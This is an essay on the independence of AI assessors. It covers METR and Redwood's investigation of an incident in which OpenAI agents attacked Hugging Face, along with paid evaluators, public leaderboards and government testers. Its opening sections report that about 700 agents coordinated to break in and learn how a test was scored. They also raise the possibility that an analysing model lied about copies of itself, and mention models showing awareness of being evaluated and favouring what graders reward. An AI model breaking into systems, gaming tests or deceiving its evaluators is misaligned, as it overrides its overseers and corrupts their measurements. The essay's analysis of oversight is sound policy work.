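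Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis agents made ordinary mistakes, some of which went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One failed to say clearly that the conduct it was describing was malicious and deceptive. A second agent, asked to review the same conduct, suggested that the first might have been too harsh.

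The worst possibility is that GPT-5.6 Sol lied. The investigators noticed no lies, but they were not confident they would have caught one. The model had already cooperated with other agents in activity it knew to be unwanted. Here it was judging the conduct of copies of itself and of a closely related model, which an accountant would call a self-review threat.

Some findings depend on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement much more than others. The count of about 1,200 agents using the message channel is fairly reliable because a plain text search can find them. The estimate that about 700 of them joined the attack came from the model's classification of the transcripts. Findings that something rarely happened are the most vulnerable to errors in its judgement. For example, the investigators reported that agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive humans, but a model biased towards excusing the agents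 would have produced the same result. They acknowledged that their scans could not rule out much clearer cases of attempted deception.

The investigators also needed OpenAI's help to read the evidence. OpenAI's safety filters got in the way of the analysis until OpenAI switched them off. OpenAI also raised the investigators' limit on using the model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The free use of the model was closer to a subsidy than it is in an ordinary evaluation. METR could probably have paid $400,000 for it, but paying would not have made the model more reliable.

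A model from another company would have had less in common with the agents under investigation. OpenAI would have had good reason not to send its confidential transcripts to a competitor, but it could have run a freely downloadable model on its own computers. Even a less capable model could have reclassified a random sample of the transcripts. If it had found many more cases of deception, the investigators would have known to distrust the first count.

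### What OpenAI could remove or change

Almost all the evidence was non-public, so OpenAI was entitled to redact most of what the investigators had to report. Where OpenAI removed something, the two sides tried to agree on wording to tell readers what kind of information was missing. The investigators also stated on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing important beyond the removals mentioned in the text.

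This is a good safeguard. If OpenAI had insisted on hiding an important fact and refused to let the investigators describe the omission, the investigators could still have warned readers without revealing the fact. Charnock and colleagues recommend something similar for embedded assessments.

Most of the marked redactions concern OpenAI's intellectual property. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 quotations in the public version, and the investigators had to paraphrase any others they used. OpenAI also removed some figures, including details of the scale of its experiments, and some context about how it had trained and used the main model. The removal of that context is the most frustrating for readers, because the investigation's scope had already excluded any study of how training had caused the behaviour.

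The first-page statement covers only redactions. OpenAI also commented on successive drafts, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. These changes are not marked the way the removed numbers are, so readers can't tell where the investigators softened a sentence after OpenAI commented.

METR admits that its relations with developers affected its judgement calls in this investigation. Wijk and colleagues write that they were "consciously aware" that they might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced the drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their substantive claims. METR dealt with a similar problem with Anthropic in March and May 2026 by publishing separate reviews of the original and revised reports. That would have worked less well here, because the early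 drafts rested on much poorer data. Publishing OpenAI's comments, with any secrets removed, would have been more informative.

### Whether this was an independent investigation

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published the same day, calls the work a "third-party assessment" and the resulting publication an independent report. Under Stanford CRFM's stricter definition, an assessment done under an agreement with the developer would probably be second-party.

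Two US senators criticised the terms of the investigation. Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI on 9 September that it "may have limited an independent audit" (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026), citing reporting by The New York Times that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data from only one week. He also suggested that the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged, pointing to nearly 20,000 posts that researchers had found later. According to CyberScoop, Josh Hawley accused OpenAI of giving the outside investigators too few details and resources, and said they had "limited visibility" into what led to the attack and what followed it. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

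Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also called the outside investigation incomplete and limited in scope. Senator Hawley sent OpenAI a letter with 16 questions to answer by 1 October. The letter cannot force OpenAI to reply, but a Senate committee can issue a subpoena, which METR and Redwood could not.

The senators' complaints are mostly about what OpenAI withheld. A more basic objection is that the investigators should not have accepted these terms. OpenAI could tell the public that it had opened itself to an independent investigation while deciding what the investigators could ask, see and publish. A public refusal by METR would have been a warning, and OpenAI might have offered better terms to avoid the embarrassment. METR could have credibly threatened to refuse publicly, since OpenAI had already announced that the two would work together.

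The public learned a good deal that OpenAI had not told it. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that the attack involved about 700 agents; earlier accounts had suggested one or two. The investigators also found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. Most accounts had said they did it to steal the answers, but they already had a way to produce answers.

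Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, compared OpenAI's report with the investigators'. OpenAI's 37-page report described events before and after the attack, which the investigators could not cover. In it, OpenAI also admitted that its monitoring had failed to alert the staff running the test. But the report included neither real examples of the agents' messages nor the instructions OpenAI had used. The investigators' 91-page report quoted the agents directly.

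Some of the credit for making the facts public belongs to Hugging Face and OpenAI. Hugging Face had already published a technical account of the attack on 29 July, and OpenAI had described the agents' message channel at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. Hugging Face did not need OpenAI's permission to publish, but it could see only what the agents had done to its own systems, not what they had written to one another beforehand.

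The investigators' account of what the agents did in that week deserves a lot of trust. They tested whether their data was complete, published their doubts and reported a much bigger incident than most people had imagined. Their work gives hardly any reason to trust OpenAI's safeguards or its response, because they could not examine either. They also did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike and others to validate its key findings, but they were working as its advisers.

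### What an air-accident investigator could have done

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents. Congress funds it, and the aircraft's manufacturer does not decide whether it investigates. Its legal powers set it apart from METR and Redwood in three main ways.

NTSB investigators can inspect a company's facilities and records, and the Board can issue subpoenas that a court will enforce. The Board alone decides how to test the wreckage, who does the testing and who watches. With similar powers over an AI incident, investigators could have insisted on running the main model under secure conditions, even if OpenAI had blocked its own staff from accessing it.

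The Board also decides the scope of its investigation. Because it must establish the facts and probable cause of an accident, it can follow the evidence back through maintenance, design and training. A manufacturer cannot limit the investigation to the week of the crash or rule out questions about its own safety practices.

Finally, the Board decides what to publish. Companies can propose findings, which normally go into a public file, but they cannot edit the Board's report. The law protects trade secrets, though the Board can disclose them when public health and safety require it, after the company has had a chance to comment. The Board may not release cockpit audio, but it must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident. In the OpenAI investigation, the company itself set the limit of 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning.

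The Board still needs the manufacturer's help, because the manufacturer may be the only one that fully understands a new aircraft. The Board therefore lets the company's engineers take part under its direction. In June 2024, the Board punished Boeing for giving journalists unreleased information about the investigation of a panel that had blown off a 737 in flight. Boeing lost access to the investigation's information and could not question witnesses at the public hearing, and the Board said it would subpoena any records it needed. In the OpenAI investigation, only OpenAI could have excluded the other party.

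US law also bars plaintiffs from using the Board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies one less reason to resist an investigation. OpenAI had no such protection, and its lawyers had reason to prefer a narrow investigation. A law that gave AI investigators stronger powers could offer developers similar protection in return.

METR and Redwood's report is more fairly compared with a preliminary air-accident report than with a finished investigation, which often takes more than a year. The Board usually issues a preliminary report within about a month, with basic facts and no probable cause. METR and Redwood published four weeks after reaching their agreement with OpenAI, and called their own answers preliminary. Unlike them, the Board continues investigating after its preliminary report, whether or not the company wants it to.

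### METR's proposal for future incidents

METR published a plan for outside investigations of AI incidents on 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the plan. METR wants AI companies to log incidents in which agents act against people's intentions and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. METR had already documented 44 incidents across several developers in its Frontier Risk Report.

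Investigators would first establish what happened, including whether the agents deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, checking whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour and whether it had appeared suddenly. They would also assess whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the cause or only the symptoms.

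OpenAI's terms met part of this plan.

| METR's proposal | The investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model |
| Study complete transcripts, or the environments the agents worked in | Nearly complete transcripts for one week |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers, in some depth |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
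| Take weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how they influenced the model's behaviour. This could show which part of the training caused the behaviour, but it would probably be expensive, and the developer would have to do much of the work or give outsiders very deep access.

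METR accepts that a narrower first investigation can get basic facts to the public sooner, and the work at OpenAI fits that description. The danger is that a developer will stop after the first investigation. Wijk and colleagues call their work "an excellent precedent", and OpenAI did set a good one by sharing raw transcripts so soon after an incident. But the next developer could also cite the work as a precedent for choosing the questions itself, and may be less willing than OpenAI to invite the investigators back.

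On 30 September METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the US Senate. According to METR, it covered the Hugging Face incident, patterns in the risks from AI agents across the industry, and ways to anticipate future incidents better. During their autumn visit, METR and Redwood staff tested OpenAI's internal monitoring, a subject OpenAI had excluded in July. But they tested the monitoring OpenAI had by then, and could not establish why the earlier version had failed.

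## Assessors who sell their work to developers

METR and Redwood took no fee from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Other assessors charge the companies whose models they test, and some have investors who expect a return. These assessors need the developer's permission as much as METR does, and they also want the developer's money.

### The case for charging

Apollo Research generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market price. It wants evaluation to become a thriving industry modelled on larger, better-established ones. It considers fees the right arrangement for now but accepts that other ways of paying may become promising once the field is in better shape.

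OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers payment to all its outside assessors because the field needs stable funding. The payment, which some assessors decline, may be a fee or may cover the cost of using OpenAI's models, and it never depends on the results.

The argument has some force, because many of Gujarat's pollution auditors couldn't afford to take the readings they reported. An AI assessor that lives on small grants might also skip necessary work. Donors can create conflicts of interest too. Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that the same funders often support both evaluation groups and the policy organisations that campaign for governments to rely on evaluations. Opponents can then accuse the campaigners of seeking business for groups that share their funders.

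Leicht would like evaluators to be more strictly for-profit businesses, with less attachment to a mission. But in this proposal, government institutes and civil society groups would hire them, whereas in Apollo's arrangement the developer is the customer.

### What Apollo's rules prevent

Apollo has published four rules on conflicts of interest. Each stops an obvious abuse and leaves a subtler one possible.

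- Apollo refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome. A developer therefore can't offer a bonus for a clean result, but it can still decide whether to hire Apollo again.
- It refuses other grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. This stops a developer from buying goodwill with a large gift. The rule doesn't limit the size of the fees, and a "fair market value" is hard to check when there are so few sellers.
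- Anyone with a financial interest in a developer must stay out of that developer's evaluation. The rule applies to individuals, so it can't remove Apollo's own interest in keeping a client. It also isn't clear that hoping for a job at the developer would count.
- Apollo refuses work that would misrepresent its research. That rules out a false report, but a report can be accurate and still answer only the questions the developer wanted to ask.

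The hope of repeat business is the biggest remaining threat to these assessors' independence. Suppose an assessor could make $1 million in profit from future work for a developer, and thinks a harsh report would cut its chance of getting that work from 90% to 60%. The harsh report would cost it $300,000 on average, even if every contract pays a flat fee. METR also risks losing access if it writes a harsh report, but it has no fees at stake.

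A paid assessor also benefits from a reputation for strictness, because a developer that wants to convince sceptics gains little from the approval of an assessor known to approve everything. This incentive to be strict is strongest when the developer's audience can tell strict assessors from lenient ones, and weakest when the developer only needs to show that someone outside the company has done an assessment.

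### Apollo's investors and its monitoring product

In its early years, Apollo Research was a project under a nonprofit sponsor. It says that by May 2024 the UK AI Security Institute had hired it to develop tests for deception, and that it had tested OpenAI's service for customising models before release. In 2025 it ran evaluations for "all major labs", according to its *About Apollo*.

In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) explained that demand for its work was growing quickly and a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. The venture firm 50Y led the first round of investment, and none of the investors Apollo named is an AI developer. Philanthropy still pays for Apollo's governance work and some of its research.

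Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of Apollo and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who became a prominent critic of that company. If the board grows to six, a second seat will be reserved, so mission directors would still hold only a third of the seats. The other directors could outvote them, but they could see Apollo's dealings with clients and raise objections.

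The investment pays for a separate team that builds tools for monitoring AI agents. Apollo plans to sell these first to companies at the frontier of developing or using agents, and then more widely. Some of the first customers could therefore be developers that Apollo also evaluates. Apollo's second rule covers grants and investments, but not sales of software. Sarbanes-Oxley restricts auditors from selling other services like this to the companies they audit, but no such law covers Apollo.

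The product could also bias Apollo in the opposite direction. A finding that agents scheme against their users, and that existing monitors miss it, would help sell a better monitor. Leicht describes a related incentive to report dramatic results, which attract media coverage. Developers may welcome such results too, because evidence that a model can scheme is also evidence that it is clever. So a paid assessor might exaggerate what a model can do while being too lenient about the developer's safeguards.

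### What OpenAI's contracts require

OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with assessors who test models before release. The excerpts show how much control a developer can have over the results, even if its payments are harmless.

One excerpt lets an assessor use its work for non-commercial research and academic publication as long as it reveals no confidential information. The assessor must also submit the text to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing" before publishing it. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpt does not limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing approval.

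The contracts also define confidential information broadly. It includes whatever an assessor creates or discovers by using an unreleased model, as well as the terms of the agreement, so an assessor might need permission to tell readers about the restrictions it works under. OpenAI partly solved this problem by publishing the excerpts. Another excerpt lifts the restrictions after two years, except for trade secrets, and allows non-commercial researchers to publish results from models that the public can already use. Both exceptions apply only after the decision to release the model has been made.

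The terms for Apollo's placement inside OpenAI, announced in November 2026, are better. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's summary. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge those conclusions.

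Apollo is also restricted in what it can publish from conversations. If an OpenAI engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal. This rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes. It also lets the company learn before publication what its employees have told the assessors, which may make some of them less willing to talk.

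Transluce faces similar controls, although it is accepting no payment for its own six weeks at OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least someone outside the company's management will see them.

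In September 2026 OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessments. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would get time to fix problems before an assessor published them. Computer security researchers often give companies such a delay, because publishing a flaw at once would help attackers. The case for a delay is weaker when an assessor finds that a model deceives its users, because users could protect themselves if they knew, and the developer could use the delay to present the problem as already solved.

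### Whether closeness makes better tests

The developers' case for working closely with assessors is that outsiders who know little about a system will test it badly. The fullest statement of it is the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members include the leading American developers. It describes three uses for outsiders:

- Confirmation, in which assessors rerun the developer's tests or check its methods and reasoning.
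- Robustness, in which assessors apply methods of their own or try to break the safeguards.
- Supplementation, in which outside experts add skills or staff that the developer lacks, for example by designing a test of biological weapons knowledge.

The Forum reasonably holds that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but "do not replace" it. It also leaves the developer to decide when an outside assessment is appropriate and how deep it should go, and suggests that checking the developer's own work may be enough for a model that is far from a dangerous threshold. The developer would normally judge that distance from its internal tests, so a mistake in those tests could also lead it to commission too little outside checking.

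The Forum lists independence of judgement among the features of a good assessment. It gives detail on expertise, access and security, but no comparable detail on who should choose the assessor, what ties to the developer are acceptable or who can stop publication. It would even let a sufficiently separate internal team do some of the open-ended testing, which would leave the developer checking itself.

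The Forum is more persuasive on the practical benefits of working closely with developers. To rerun a test properly, an assessor may need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, because small changes to any of these can alter the result. The Forum notes that such reruns can expose errors in the original test. An assessor can find those errors only if the developer shares enough detail.

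OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download, is a good example. OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could retrain the model to be dangerous in biology or hacking by trying to do it itself. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat the experiment, so OpenAI spent several weeks showing its methods and results to outside assessors, who recommended changes. It recorded which changes it adopted and why it rejected the rest. Readers can therefore see where the assessors disagreed with the company, but not whether the assessors would have designed a different experiment if they had been able to run one.

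#### Three days with a nearly finished model

Apollo Research's record supports the argument for working more closely with developers. In September 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for strategic deception and sabotage. Apollo says it had access to a near-final version for three days and could read the model's chain of thought on two of them.

In another assessment, Apollo found that a model called Argon misbehaved much less than its predecessors. But Argon also wrote more often that it might be in a test, which made Apollo less confident in the improvement. At one point it wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". More tests of the same kind would not settle whether the improvement was real.

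Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It proposes embedded assessment instead. This would also mean more work for companies like Apollo, but METR, which has no fees to gain, has reached much the same conclusion.

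Apollo's close work with OpenAI has already produced findings that must have been unwelcome to OpenAI. Apollo Research reports that, in joint research, the two organisations showed that models could increasingly favour what the grader would reward over what users had asked for as training went on. They had also tested OpenAI's methods for training models not to scheme. In the present pilot, Apollo must judge whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert their developers. Its earlier work makes it unusually well qualified for this, but also creates a self-review threat if OpenAI's current training uses anything that Apollo helped to improve.

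Within three weeks of the announcement, Apollo complained publicly about its access. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers quoted in *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

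The complaint is some evidence that the hope of repeat business has not kept Apollo from speaking up. But Apollo's four rules restrict only Apollo and do not require OpenAI to let it assess a second model.

### LMArena and the choice of the best score

LMArena, originally called Chatbot Arena, began in 2023 as a project by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. It became the best-known public ranking of chatbots. A visitor types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into a score for each model, on a scale like the one used to rank chess players:

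P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

A model that is 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of the contests between them. LMArena measures which models people prefer, not whether they are safe, but developers treat a high ranking as valuable publicity. The public casts the votes, so LMArena cannot mark a favoured model generously, but it does decide which models take part, how often they appear and which scores it publishes.

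*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined those decisions using combined records of about 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that LMArena let some developers privately test several unreleased versions of a model and then publish a score only for the version they chose. Meta tested 27 versions before it released its Llama 4 models.

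When a developer tests many versions of a model, luck alone can raise the top score. If Meta's 27 versions were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model to see how much scores varied, and the copies finished 17 points apart, with other models in between.

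New votes after a model's release would gradually remove that kind of luck, but not the advantage of choosing the version whose style LMArena's voters prefer. Private testing also gives a developer data on what those voters ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the contests, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had received about 30% combined. Developers can apparently use such data to raise a model's LMArena score without making the model better overall. When the researchers trained a small model with a large share of LMArena data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it did not improve on a general knowledge exam.

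Some of the critics worked at Cohere, a developer whose models had done less well in the ranking, so they had a conflict of interest too. This is a reason to check their work, much of which used public data.

LMArena replied that the paper contained factual errors and misleading statements. It had disclosed in March 2024 its policy on testing unreleased models, and it argued that a developer that chose to submit fewer models had not been treated unfairly. It rejected a simulation in the paper that assumed the versions were more alike than real models are. It also saw no sense in publishing scores for models that the public couldn't try, though it was willing to change how it selected models for contests.

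The first of these replies misses the main point. A reader who knows that a developer may test privately still doesn't know how many versions it tried before publishing this score. LMArena could have published that number without revealing anything about the rejected versions.

In April 2025 Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick model ranked second on LMArena. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which was different from the one it released. When LMArena tested the released version, it came 32nd. LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy did not match what it expected from developers. It then changed the policy and published more than 2,000 head-to-head contests between models so that people could judge the answers themselves. LMArena probably would not have done this if it had depended completely on Meta's goodwill.

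LMArena has since become a business, raising $100 million in May 2025 at a valuation of $600 million. In September it began selling evaluations to AI developers and other companies. By January 2026 its sales were running at about $30 million a year and investors valued it at $1.7 billion. The 2025 paper covers the period before these sales began, so it can't show whether payment has affected the ranking. It does show that a ranking can favour large developers without payment, because LMArena needed their newest models to attract visitors.

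### When a developer buys the assessor

Scale AI sold training data to most of the leading developers. In 2024 it began publishing rankings of their models, based on questions it kept secret so that they would not end up in the models' training data. The company had a conflict of interest from the start because it was ranking its own customers, although favouring one would have annoyed the others.

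In June 2025 Scale announced an investment from Meta that valued Scale at more than $29 billion. Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of the company, without voting rights. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work but stayed on Scale's board.

Scale's other customers reacted quickly. Reuters reported that Google, the largest, planned to leave, and OpenAI confirmed that it was winding down its work with Scale. Both had bought training data rather than rankings, and they seem to have worried mainly that Meta would learn about their research. The same worry applies to an assessor that holds a developer's secrets. A rival of Meta would be unwise to give unreleased models to a company half owned by Meta, even if its staff are honest.

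Scale kept publishing rankings, and they do not appear to have favoured its new owner. When it launched a difficult programming test called SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025, models from OpenAI and Anthropic ranked highest. That is mildly reassuring, though Meta had no model at the time that could credibly have been ranked first. Bias would be harder to spot in the choice of what to test, or in the order of closely matched models lower in the rankings.

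OpenAI went further in March 2026, when it announced that it would buy Promptfoo outright. Promptfoo makes software that attacks AI applications to find their weaknesses, and according to OpenAI, more than a quarter of the 500 largest American companies used it. Those customers often tested applications built on models from several developers. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for business agents. Promptfoo's founders promised to keep the basic tool open source and to continue supporting other developers' models and serving existing customers.

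The open-source promise protects users of the tool because anyone can inspect the code. If OpenAI made the attacks on its own models gentler, a competitor could point out the change or maintain a separate version. There is no such protection for judgements by Promptfoo's staff. If they compared OpenAI's models with Anthropic's, that would now be an in-house evaluation, whatever name it was published under.

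OpenAI may have wanted to buy Goodfire, an assessor that it was about to let into its offices. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered paying over $5 billion for the company, which studies the internal workings of AI models and is one of the four assessors in the November 2026 programme. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. Its work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to make their models safer, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

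Goodfire's refusal counts in its favour, but the prospect of an offer that size could influence an assessor long before anyone makes one. Investors in a young company usually get their money back when it is sold or goes public, and AI developers are among the few buyers with both the money and a use for an evaluation company. Apollo's rules prevent a developer from investing in Apollo while it evaluates that developer's models, but they don't cover an offer to buy the whole company.

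## Government testers: the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are publicly funded government bodies. They do not sell evaluations to the developers they test, and a developer cannot acquire them as it could a private assessor. But both need a developer's agreement to test a model before release, and both answer to politicians who have their own interests in AI.

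### What public funding provides

The UK set up AISI in 2023. The US body began as the AI Safety Institute under an executive order that same year and became CAISI under President Trump. In autumn 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

In 2024 the AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that third-party evaluations often have legitimacy because evaluators are independent and free of conflicts of interest, "including in choosing which risks to evaluate for". It also wrote that state bodies can use national security information in their tests. An official with the right clearance may know which groups are trying to build a weapon and what they lack, which helps in judging whether a model would provide it. AISI also protects developers' secrets with government security procedures and uses code names for each company and each pre-release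 test.

CAISI is much smaller than AISI. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts half of a two-year, $10 million government loan, which brings CAISI's total to about $15 million this year. It reports that AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons put AISI's budget at roughly $80–90 million a year. METR, which is funded mainly by donations, also receives far more money than CAISI.

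### Agreements that a developer can decline

AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations". It also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind and a partnership with Microsoft. CAISI signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk.

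CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI evaluates models before and after release, and developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies may take part, and some of the testing can be classified. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that developers had still not released.

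NIST did not say whether a developer may withhold a particular model, how long CAISI has to test it, or whether the company may review or block a report. The agreements are voluntary, so a developer can presumably withhold a model without breaking any law. Transformer reports that later that month the Commerce Department, NIST's parent agency, removed the details of the three new agreements from its website without explanation. OpenAI's published contract excerpts include more about its power over private assessors than NIST's announcement does about any company's power over CAISI.

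AISI's 2024 list of what it needs from developers shows how much they can grant or refuse:

- a version of the model that the developer hasn't trained to turn down harmful requests
- the ability to switch off other safeguards and to train the model further
- regular talks with the staff who know the model best, and the results of the developer's own tests
- enough time, which means one to two weeks for a light automated check with reporting, and several weeks for the deepest tests
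- a guarantee that the developer will not log the tests.

The last item matters because a developer that records AISI's questions could use them to prepare its models, which was also the worry about FrontierMath. AISI has a safeguard against pressure when a release is close. Before it gets the model, it designs and approves its experiments and drafts the report, including the kinds of headline findings it expects. This makes it harder to swap in an easier question after seeing the results, though it would not stop a developer from asking for cuts to the final text.

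An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 created another voluntary route to early testing. It asks developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Thirty days would be enough for most of AISI's tests. The White House finalised its framework for this testing in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

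### Who runs the testers

Public testers recruit from the companies they test because much of the expertise is there. In its first months, AISI hired leaders from DeepMind and Oxford. In mid-2026, CAISI's head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI. This kind of hiring creates conflicts of interest, because staff may own shares in a developer or want to work for one later. A government on a tight budget will also find it hard to match a leading developer's pay.

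AISI also has ties to other parts of the British government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. Transformer attributes AISI's influence across government partly to such ties. They also mean that some of the people who assess the models are close to those who make AI policy.

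Ties to a developer caused a dispute at CAISI in April 2026. The Commerce Department had chosen Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, but he lasted four days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a department official said it had decided to go in a different direction. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that Burns was forced out after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

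If the Post is right, the administration objected to one company in particular. A rule against hiring a director straight from any developer would be easy to defend, but objecting to only one developer does little for CAISI's independence from developers. It also gives the next director reason to think that the job depends on which companies the White House likes.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July. Axios reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and CAISI still had no permanent leader in November. ABC News carried an Associated Press story that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a more specific account from The Information, in which three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to its science adviser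 and its cyber director.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry. Supporters think closeness to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money. Both could happen, since an adviser close to the president may have more influence but less freedom to contradict him in public.

### A government that promotes what it tests

When the Trump administration reorganised CAISI, the Commerce Department announced that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation in AI and serve as the industry's main point of contact in government. Accountants would call this an advocacy threat. Some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI out of Commerce because that department exists to promote economic growth. They have discussed the departments of Energy, State and War, but the War Department uses AI models itself, which makes it a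 customer of the industry CAISI assesses.

AISI is not free of this conflict either, because it belongs to Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

Developers can also influence a public tester by lobbying the politicians above it. In Transformer's account, the administration's decision to put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models resulted from a struggle among people with access to the president, including several business leaders, and CAISI played only a peripheral part. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's susceptibility to outside interests undermines trust in its ability to oversee AI. Even if a company could not pay CAISI a fee, it could still try to persuade the White House to ignore CAISI's findings.

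#### The halt to publication

In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they implemented a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order created a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the White House about the pause. He noted that the order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share those assessments with developers and researchers, and he asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research as far as possible. CAISI was still not publishing in November, according to ABC News.

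Testers have good reasons to keep some results secret, since a detailed report on how a model broke into a network could help a criminal do the same. But they can publish their conclusions and leave out the methods. A paper by Canada's AI safety institute, described in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), similarly recommends as much transparency as possible, with exceptions for dangerous details.

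CAISI did publish at least one assessment after the June order, a joint report with AISI in July on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. CAISI and AISI found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models in hacking ability and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks during the tests. CAISI had earlier published critical evaluations of models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, and Budd praised those evaluations for steering businesses away from unsafe Chinese products.

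These findings may well be accurate, and AISI's name on the Kimi report makes that one easier to believe. But the choice of what to publish could still be biased. If a government publishes the weaknesses of foreign models and keeps those of domestic models secret, readers could easily conclude that the domestic models are safer, even if every report is true.

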